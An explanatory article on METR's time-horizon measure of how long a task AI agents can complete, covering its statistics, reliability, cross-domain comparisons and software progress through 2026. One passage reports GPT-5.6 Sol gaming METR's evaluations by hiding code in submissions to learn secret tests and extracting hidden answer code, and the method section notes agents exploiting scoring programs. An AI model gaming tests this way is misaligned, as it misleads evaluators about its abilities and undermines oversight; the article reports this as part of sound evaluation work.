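# How the length of task AI agents can finish varies across software, computer use and physical control

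## How the time horizon of an AI agent is measured

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a mouse and keyboard, to work through a task step by step. Researchers often measure an agent's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a given probability. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, called its human time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Unless another percentage is given, "time horizon" means the 50% time horizon.

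METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. Those figures are for software and closely related work. Agents manage much shorter tasks when they have to operate a desktop through its screen, drive a car or handle objects. How much can be concluded from this gap depends on how researchers measure the horizons.

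### People, agents and a curve

METR first measures how long people take to complete a set of tasks. The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a later version has 228. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

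METR measures a task's human time by paying professionals to attempt it and timing them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, work in the same computing environment as the agents, and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a single very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. The 2025 paper drew on more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

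Some tasks do not fit this scheme. Seven machine learning research problems had a fixed limit of eight hours, so METR set their human time at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for about that long as the pass mark. For other tasks, METR had no usable successful attempt by a person, so it used an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, that 29% of the 228 tasks relied on such estimates.

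METR then connects each model to a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The resulting agent attempts every task several times (eight in the original study, more recently six), and a program scores each attempt. If a task is scored on a scale, METR converts the score to pass or fail using a threshold that represents human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work.

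The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time of a task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is the slope. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t counts how many times t must double to reach h. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference is zero and the formula gives one half, whatever the slope. Each further doubling of human time divides the agent's odds of success by exp(β). The fitting procedure searches for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Because similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together, METR gives each task in a family of n related tasks a weight of 1/√n. (METR's own notes use natural logarithms, which changes the numerical value of β but leaves the curve the same.)

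If an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a slope of 0.6, its 80% horizon is about two hours. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, and 2 to the power 2.3 is about five, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. On tasks longer than ten hours, the agent's chance of success falls gradually, to 35% at 20 hours and 23% at 40 hours. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

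A rival curve starts from a constant failure rate. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every additional minute of human time, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Under this formula the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and there is no separate slope to estimate.

The 80% horizon is less reliable than the 50% horizon, because METR does not measure it separately. Both come from a logistic curve with only two adjustable numbers, so results at one end of the curve can move the other end. The curve makes success on very short tasks nearly certain, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of the failures by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but almost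 doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

An employer might want an agent to be 99% reliable. In a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a time horizon at that level would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of length. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

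### What the number does not mean

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon may therefore need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours. Running for eight hours does not show that an agent has an eight-hour horizon.

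The people METR times are closer to new hires or freelance contractors than to employees who know the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not equal a day of such an employee's work. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. For example, one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times reasonably well and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. The easiest issue for maintainers, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes, yet three models failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that an agent with a horizon of several hours may not reliably do what someone who knows the codebase well can do in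 twenty minutes.

The time horizon is also measured on a limited range of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can mark. Hardly any can be ruined by a single mistake, and none require cooperating with other people, as most projects lasting months do. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Agents improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, though, so the evidence points more to lower performance on messy work than to slower progress.

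Even within the suite, the 50% success rate at the horizon is an average over tasks that an agent finds easier or harder. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the agents. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Human time leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular agent, and running the agent again will turn fewer failures into successes than the success rate alone would suggest.

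METR counts work as a single long task only if its later parts depend on the earlier ones. An agent that solves 1,000 mathematics problems, each of which takes a person an hour, has therefore done a one-hour task 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A thousand people could each solve one of the problems within the hour without knowing what the others had found. Searching ten million words for a single fact can be divided in the same way. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A project that takes a person a 40-hour week can be a 40-hour task if its parts are connected like this, but a week of unrelated errands is a series of shorter tasks.

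### How far the numbers can be trusted

The early suite had the fewest tasks near the time horizons of the best models. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out that the longest horizon rose from one hour to four hours during 2025, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because it solved none of the six tasks between two and four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the developer may have been reluctant to train its model in that field. With so few tasks, one or two more successes can raise a horizon noticeably.

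The post raised two other objections. One is that descriptions of the tasks are public, so a developer could train on similar problems, deliberately or not. METR later recalculated the horizons using only its private tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is good at the optimisation problems common among the public tasks. The recalculation helps to detect memorised tasks, but it cannot rule out heavy training on the same kinds of task, which was the main concern in the post.

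The other objection, that a logistic curve yields exponential growth almost by construction, is much weaker. Nguyen and Fithian note that the models' release dates play no part in fitting the curves, so nothing in the method forces the horizons to rise steadily over time. METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard fit on Claude Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of fit. Results from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon.

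Enlarging the suite to 228 tasks relieved the shortage only briefly, because the models improved too. No task in the suite takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours measured on it are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

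The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts lie within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably somewhat shorter than their labels. A rough correction for this lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40%. METR also discards failed human attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction, because those failures are evidence that a task takes longer than the successful attempts alone would indicate. METR discards them because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a payment scheme that made it profitable to give up early and move on.

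*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026), tested how much these uncertainties affect the final results. It found that counting the failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

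The growth trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can distort the trend. Such an error is possible because the longest tasks most often have estimated times, and because METR may have had stronger people attempting the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. A factor of 2.3 makes small differences between kinds of work meaningless, but it is far too small to explain the 40- to 100-fold gap METR reports between software and visual computer use.

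Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the two with a flexible one and found that it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for agents than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship is close to a straight line up to about 30 hours, where the suite ends. There are no data for longer tasks, such as a 40-hour project, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why those tasks should follow the same line.

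## The 2025 comparison of time horizons in nine benchmarks

METR measured the first time horizons on its own tasks and checked them against one outside benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same period. They suspected that the difference came from the benchmark's time labels, which estimate how long an engineer who already knows the code would need. The labels may underestimate the time for easy repairs more than for hard ones. That would widen the range of task lengths, so the same progress would cover more doublings.

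In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng extended the check to other kinds of work in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, the first systematic comparison of time horizons between domains. They chose nine existing benchmarks with some evidence of how long the tasks take people and public scores for many leading models. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the horizons are out of date. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still repeats the main result, an estimate that computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning.

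### Getting a horizon from published scores

METR's original method needs the result of every agent on every task, but most leaderboards publish a single percentage for the whole benchmark. Some benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by luck. METR therefore added a term for guessing to its logistic curve:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

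Here h is the time horizon, t the human time and β the slope, as before, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. For a four-choice question c is 1/4, and for a free-answer question it is zero. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so c is 1/1000. An agent should score 62.5% on four-choice questions as long as its horizon, because it solves half and guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. Without the correction, METR would have placed the horizon where the raw score falls to 50%, but an agent with that score on four-choice questions solves only a third of them without guessing.

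Where a benchmark had results for each task or difficulty level, METR found the values of h and the slope β that best fit them. It left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, because the time a task takes humans is then too weak a predictor of whether an agent will succeed. At a β of 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

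Where only an overall score was available, METR could not estimate both the horizon h and β from that one number. It assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and solved for the h at which the predicted average score matched the published one. There is only one solution because the predicted score always rises with h.

OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer by looking at its screen, shows how this works. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the median human time on OSWorld tasks at about 112 seconds and the best agent's score in 2025 at 42.5%. That score means odds of success of 0.74, whose natural logarithm is −0.30. Dividing by 0.6 gives about −0.5. If we assume for simplicity that every task takes the median time, the horizon is half a doubling below 112 seconds, or about 79 seconds.

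METR also adjusted for human failures by dividing the average human time by the human success rate. This gives the total time spent if people attempt a task one after another until somebody succeeds. People completed 72% of the OSWorld tasks, so the correction raises the task lengths by 38% and the horizon in the example to about 109 seconds. METR applied it to OSWorld and the mathematics benchmarks but not to its own software tasks, where many people had failed for reasons that do not apply to models. This uneven treatment makes the gap between software and computer use look slightly smaller.

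The human times themselves were often rough:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to open-source software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard, from Kwa's experience with similar puzzles |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-level science questions | Average of two experts' times |
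| MATH | Mathematics contest problems | Kwa's own times on 28 problems, 24 of which he solved |
| Mock AIME | A 15-question, three-hour contest | Kwa's estimate of how a contestant should divide the three hours |
| OSWorld | Work on a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations |
| WebArena | Work on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |

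For Tesla's driver-assistance system, METR used a separate method that starts from the distance driven between interventions by the driver.

METR tested the one-score method on benchmarks where it also had detailed results. On METR's own tasks, horizons calculated from overall scores were always within a factor of two of those calculated from detailed results, and usually within 25%. The two methods agreed less well on AIME, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, where horizons calculated from overall scores grew faster. Missing scores for early 2024 models probably explain the discrepancy on AIME. The discrepancy on LiveCodeBench arose because the method assumed a slope of 0.6. The true slope is much steeper, so the method converted high scores into horizons that were far too long.

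This error grows as a score moves further from 50%. An agent that scores 80% on 20-minute tasks has a horizon of 99 minutes if the slope is 0.6, 45 minutes if it is 1.2, and more than eight hours if it is 0.3. The OSWorld example is much less sensitive because its score of 42.5% is close to 50%. A slope of 0.3 lowers its horizon only from 79 seconds to 56. The assumption therefore affects estimates of how fast computer use was improving more than estimates of where it stood in 2025, because a growth rate also depends on older and lower scores.

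METR later found that a common slope predicted unseen results on its own tasks better than a separate slope for each model, which gives some support for using one slope for many models. But that finding covers only software and related work, so it gives no reason to expect the same slope for desktop tasks.

### Horizons and growth rates in 2025

On science questions, mathematics contests and coding, the best models' horizons clustered at roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own tasks were in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes that doubled about every four months. The Mock AIME horizon doubled about every three months. The software trend was therefore not limited to METR's task suite.

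Computer-use horizons, measured on OSWorld and WebArena, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in the cluster, and about 50 times shorter for the best models of March 2025. If the cluster's horizon is 100 minutes, a 50-fold gap would put computer use at two minutes. Computer-use horizons grew at a similar rate to the cluster's, however, and METR described computer use as about two years behind.

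Tesla's system improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

People disagreed about the cause of the computer-use gap before METR published the study. In *Cross-domain time horizon*, a preliminary online version covering five domains, Kwa guessed that models were good at taking in long documents but bad at acting coherently. One reader replied that poor vision and clumsy use of the mouse were more likely causes. The final study mentions inaccurate clicks as a possible cause on OSWorld, but METR doubted that they explained the gap on WebArena, where agents can read the structure of a web page as text.

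The choice of domain can produce even larger differences than these, so a long horizon in one activity need not carry over to others. In a calculation cited by Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu applied similar reasoning to chess and found that programs of the early 1990s would already have had horizons of hours or days. Modern chess programs would have horizons of decades, although nobody has measured how well people play when given decades to think.

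### Converting a gap into a delay

If two domains improve at the same rate, the gap between their horizons corresponds to a fixed delay:

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. METR's range of 40- to 100-fold gives a delay of 21 to 27 months. Since a 2.5-fold change in the gap changes the delay by only about half a year, errors in human task times affect the delay less than they affect the gap.

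A rough check against past results supports the calculation. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, a software horizon of four minutes. Two years later, the best computer-use agents had horizons of about two minutes, so they were slightly more than two years behind.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the same 50-fold gap would take more than three years to cross. If both horizons double at the same rate, the gap stays at 50-fold, even as both become long enough to be useful. If computer-use horizons doubled every six months and software horizons every four, computer use would need 34 months to reach the level software had at the start. By then software would have doubled eight and a half times, and the gap would have grown to about 350-fold.

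METR used this kind of reasoning to suggest that horizons now measured in seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to a 40-hour week is a 1,200-fold increase, or just over ten doublings. Counting from March 2025, that would take about three and a half years if the horizon doubles every four months, and about five years if it doubles every six. The forecast depends on exponential growth continuing across this whole range, most of which is far beyond the length of any OSWorld task of the time.

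Doubling the time horizon may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was easier for software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range that computer-use agents would have to pass through to get from 2 minutes to 100. If the same is true of desktop tasks, agents could catch up faster than the formula predicts. METR could not check this because it lacked results for individual OSWorld and WebArena tasks.

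### Tasks that do not get harder as they get longer

A time horizon is useful only if longer tasks are harder for agents. For questions about videos, length has too little effect on difficulty. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If typical videos in those groups last 1 minute and 45 minutes respectively, the slope is about 0.15, well below METR's minimum. Extending this curve to 50% accuracy gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the benchmark's longest videos last an hour.

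Other video benchmarks gave similar results. GPT-4o's score on LongVideoBench fell by only 10% between the shortest and longest videos, which range from 8 seconds to an hour. Models usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on clips of 15 to 60 seconds.

One possible reason is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that success depends on the number of steps a question requires. A question may require comparing several moments in a video, but a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily require more comparisons than one about a short video.

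Video length is also a poor substitute for the time a person needs to answer a question about the video. A reader of the preliminary post guessed that a practised person could answer a question about an hour-long video in five to ten minutes by skipping through it. Kwa looked at one such question and thought it would take about three minutes with a searchable transcript. Measured human times might still predict difficulty better than video length does, but METR found no ready source of them for these questions.

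Price was also a poor guide to AI success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of about 1,400 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork that paid more than $1 million in total. Longer jobs should pay more, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with price. This is surprising because the jobs resemble those in other software benchmarks, and Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that he still could not explain it. METR advised against calculating a "task value horizon" and recommended reporting the share of the money earned or the plain success rate instead.

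The relationship can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, question length seemed to matter a great deal for GPT-4 Turbo but little for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Once a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few remaining errors may have little to do with how long people take. On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, success falls very steeply from easy to hard puzzles. The slope would match that of METR's own tasks only if the hard puzzles took people 40 times as long as the easy ones, which METR considers unlikely. The hard puzzles are probably also difficult in other ways.

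Later research found only a weak relationship between task length and success in ordinary office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate the answers of 41 language models to text-based tasks from thousands of job descriptions. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 for each doubling. The same kind of fit on METR's data gave a decline four times as steep. Errors in the time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. A likelier cause is that METR's tasks have more definite right answers. The models also answered from a single prompt, in at most 700 words, so the comparison is weak evidence about agents that work in many steps.

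A flat slope has a misleading effect on doubling times, because

doubling time = β / (monthly gain in the logarithm of the odds)

Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%, or roughly 0.03 a month in log-odds. With a slope of 0.08, the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than METR's trend for software. With METR's slope of 0.6, the same improvement would double it only about every 20 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. The similar growth rates that METR reported for software and computer use are meaningful only if their slopes are also similar.

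In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to the original benchmark, 76% of the tasks that rank as hard for people were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people found easy. Human time therefore predicts difficulty for agents to some extent in computer use, but less well than it does in software. The slope of 0.6 that METR assumed for the original OSWorld may have been too steep, in which case METR's estimate of the doubling time there was too long.

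Even a well-measured slope does not show why agents fail at long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that if a longer task simply has more steps, each with its own chance of failure, success should follow the half-life curve described earlier. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves with slopes like METR's can arise whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during each task, provided that tasks of equal length differ enough in difficulty. Such curves therefore cannot support the conclusion, which some analysts have drawn from the flatter measured curves, that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. For the same reason, the slope in one domain is no evidence about whether agents there lose track of their work.

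### Gaps in the evidence

The study has the least data on the domains where AI is weakest. Apart from driving, its evidence of short horizons comes from OSWorld and WebArena, and METR counted only OSWorld when discussing the study's limitations. Two benchmarks are too few to show whether weak domains generally catch up or stagnate. A reader of the preliminary post noticed that domains with shorter horizons seemed to be improving faster, but Tesla's slow progress in driving does not fit that pattern. Management and nursing, which METR names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills the benchmarks barely test.

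Data on how long tasks take humans also remain scarce. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, found that only a few benchmarks report these times directly. Without them, new comparisons have to rely on the same kind of estimates that METR used.

Public leaderboards often omit strong models, and developers run their models with different scaffolds, so part of an apparent trend may come from better scaffolds. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier for agents than real work in the same domain, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train on. Researchers may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make AI appear to improve faster overall than it does.

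## Software and mathematics

AI agents have their longest measured time horizons in software. In early 2025 the best model succeeded about half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues, who estimate that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures apply to checkable tasks, whose results a program can mark right or wrong. AI has advanced at least as dramatically in mathematics, but its most striking results there are proofs that no person had found, so nobody knows how long that work would take a human.

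### From one hour to 27 hours

The table gives METR's horizons for some of the strongest models of the period.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1 hour 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
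| Best public models measured by November 2026 | | up to 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks twice over this period, so small differences between rows mean little. In the first change, in January 2026, METR (2026) released the suite of 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared a few days later and succeeded at many of the new long tasks. METR first gave it a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. In early March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the 50% horizon to about 12 hours. The confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires failures as well as successes, and the suite had few tasks long enough for the model to fail.

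On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The results also became less complete, as METR had no horizons at that point for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It cautions readers against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

For the next few months, METR could judge whether a model was better than its predecessors more confidently than it could measure the model's horizon. In a June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR could not set a limit. The model's results were consistent with the existing trend. Mythos 5 still misread subtle instructions in some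 difficult tasks, and METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

In another June evaluation, the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR (2026) counted runs in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures may penalise the model for tasks it could have done honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it never did. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the prompts in the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a high rate does not reflect the model alone.

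By September METR was relying partly on other kinds of evidence. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task derived from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on what Anthropic's staff reported in a questionnaire and an interview.

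The November update added much longer tasks, which made a numerical estimate possible again. It also added open-ended tasks that require judgment, on which models did worse, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 27-hour figure excludes these open-ended tasks.

The trend agrees reasonably well with the table. Going from one hour to 27 takes 4.75 doublings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. If the model with the 27-hour horizon came out between September and November 2026, the average doubling time was about four months.

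The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fits less well. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a model had a 27-hour horizon in the autumn, the best model in February would have had a horizon of about four to seven hours. That is near the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 and close to the seven hours METR obtained using private tasks alone. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the old suite's estimate was too high and made progress in early 2026 look faster than it was.

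In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. The November figure is only slightly above the forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks than Cotra had in mind.

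### How far agents are from a 40-hour week

Some press reports give a longer figure than METR's 27 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person "about a work week". A 40-hour week is about one and a half times METR's figure.

Both statements can be true, because an agent also completes some tasks longer than its horizon. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete about 42% of 40-hour tasks. The slope may be flatter for recent models. The first pair of horizons METR published for Opus 4.6 implies a slope of about 0.37, which would raise the share to 45%. With either slope, the agent would finish some week-long tasks but fail more than half of them.

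The remaining distance to a 40-hour horizon is short:

log₂(40 / 27) ≈ 0.57 doublings

0.57 × 3.6 months ≈ 2 months

METR's trend is based on models' release dates, so the two months start with the release of the model that reached 27 hours. A public model could therefore pass 40 hours before METR measures it. If horizons doubled only every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, going from 27 to 40 hours would take four months.

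Errors in the human times matter more than the difference between 27 and 40 hours. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Applying the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for the older suite to the 27-hour figure would put the true value anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The best public model may therefore already have a 40-hour horizon, or it may be more than six months away from one.

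An employer who wants a project done without supervision will usually need a success rate above 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons, which would put today's best 80% horizon at roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. The ratio for Opus 4.6 was about 14, which would put today's best at only two hours. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will grow from these starting points to 40 hours in nine to 16 months.

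The lower estimate may be too pessimistic. *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 essay, put the 80% horizon of the best public models on METR's old suite at a little over an hour, and guessed that the figure for the best models inside the companies was a little below two hours. It also argued that the 80% figure is increasingly determined by niche tasks with little bearing on ordinary software engineering or AI research. A model that fails a few odd short tasks would then have a low 80% horizon while being quite reliable at normal programming.

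METR expects the 80% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, and its measurements up to February 2026 roughly support this. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of four minutes and an 80% horizon of 37 seconds. Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every four and a half months and the 80% horizon about every five, so the ratio between them doubled in three years.

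### Rebuilding whole programs

Outside METR's work, the longest coding jobs that agents have finished are mostly reconstructions of existing programs. In Epoch AI's benchmark MirrorCode, an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and compare the two versions' output. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, which Epoch AI judged would take a human engineer weeks. People chose the program and set up the tests, but did not help the agent while it worked.

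That seems surprising for a model with a 12-hour horizon, although the curve still gives it a 16 to 27% chance of completing a two-week, 80-hour task, depending on the slope. The design of the task probably explains more of the result. When the agent is unsure what the program should do, it can run the original to find out, so it can discover most of its mistakes soon after making them. A toolkit also consists of many commands that an agent can rebuild largely one at a time. Work that splits up this way is, by METR's definition, closer to a series of shorter tasks than to a single long one.

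Companies have used agents to rewrite much larger programs, with more human involvement. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising throughout. Claude translated nearly 49,000 lines a day, far too many for the engineer to have checked every line carefully.

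GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent took longer. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, published by the newsletter Engineer's Codex in November 2026, reports that the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work and put the cost of the AI at about $120,000. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Even a team of three would work about 6,000 hours in one year, more than 200 times METR's 27 hours.

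Neither rewrite shows that agents have a horizon of thousands of hours. In both, an engineer could notice when the work was going wrong and redirect it, whereas METR's agents have to finish alone. A rewrite also starts with an unusually complete specification, because the old program already determines which features the new one needs and how they should behave. Companies are also more likely to write about rewrites that worked than those they abandoned, so the published cases can't be used to estimate a success rate.

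They do show how much software one person can now produce with agents when the goal is fixed and the old program is available for comparison. This may matter more to an employer than the horizon does. If an engineer corrects an agent once a day, the agent only has to work well for a day at a time, even if the project lasts for months.

Some early users report similar abilities in less structured work. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests that used more than 20 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The testers gave the model practical jobs and found that it could train other models, direct teams of agents, and deploy and debug entire systems in one attempt. They called it a fully capable AI engineer. But these are impressions, and the number of tokens a model processes is a poor guide to how long a person would have needed for the same work.

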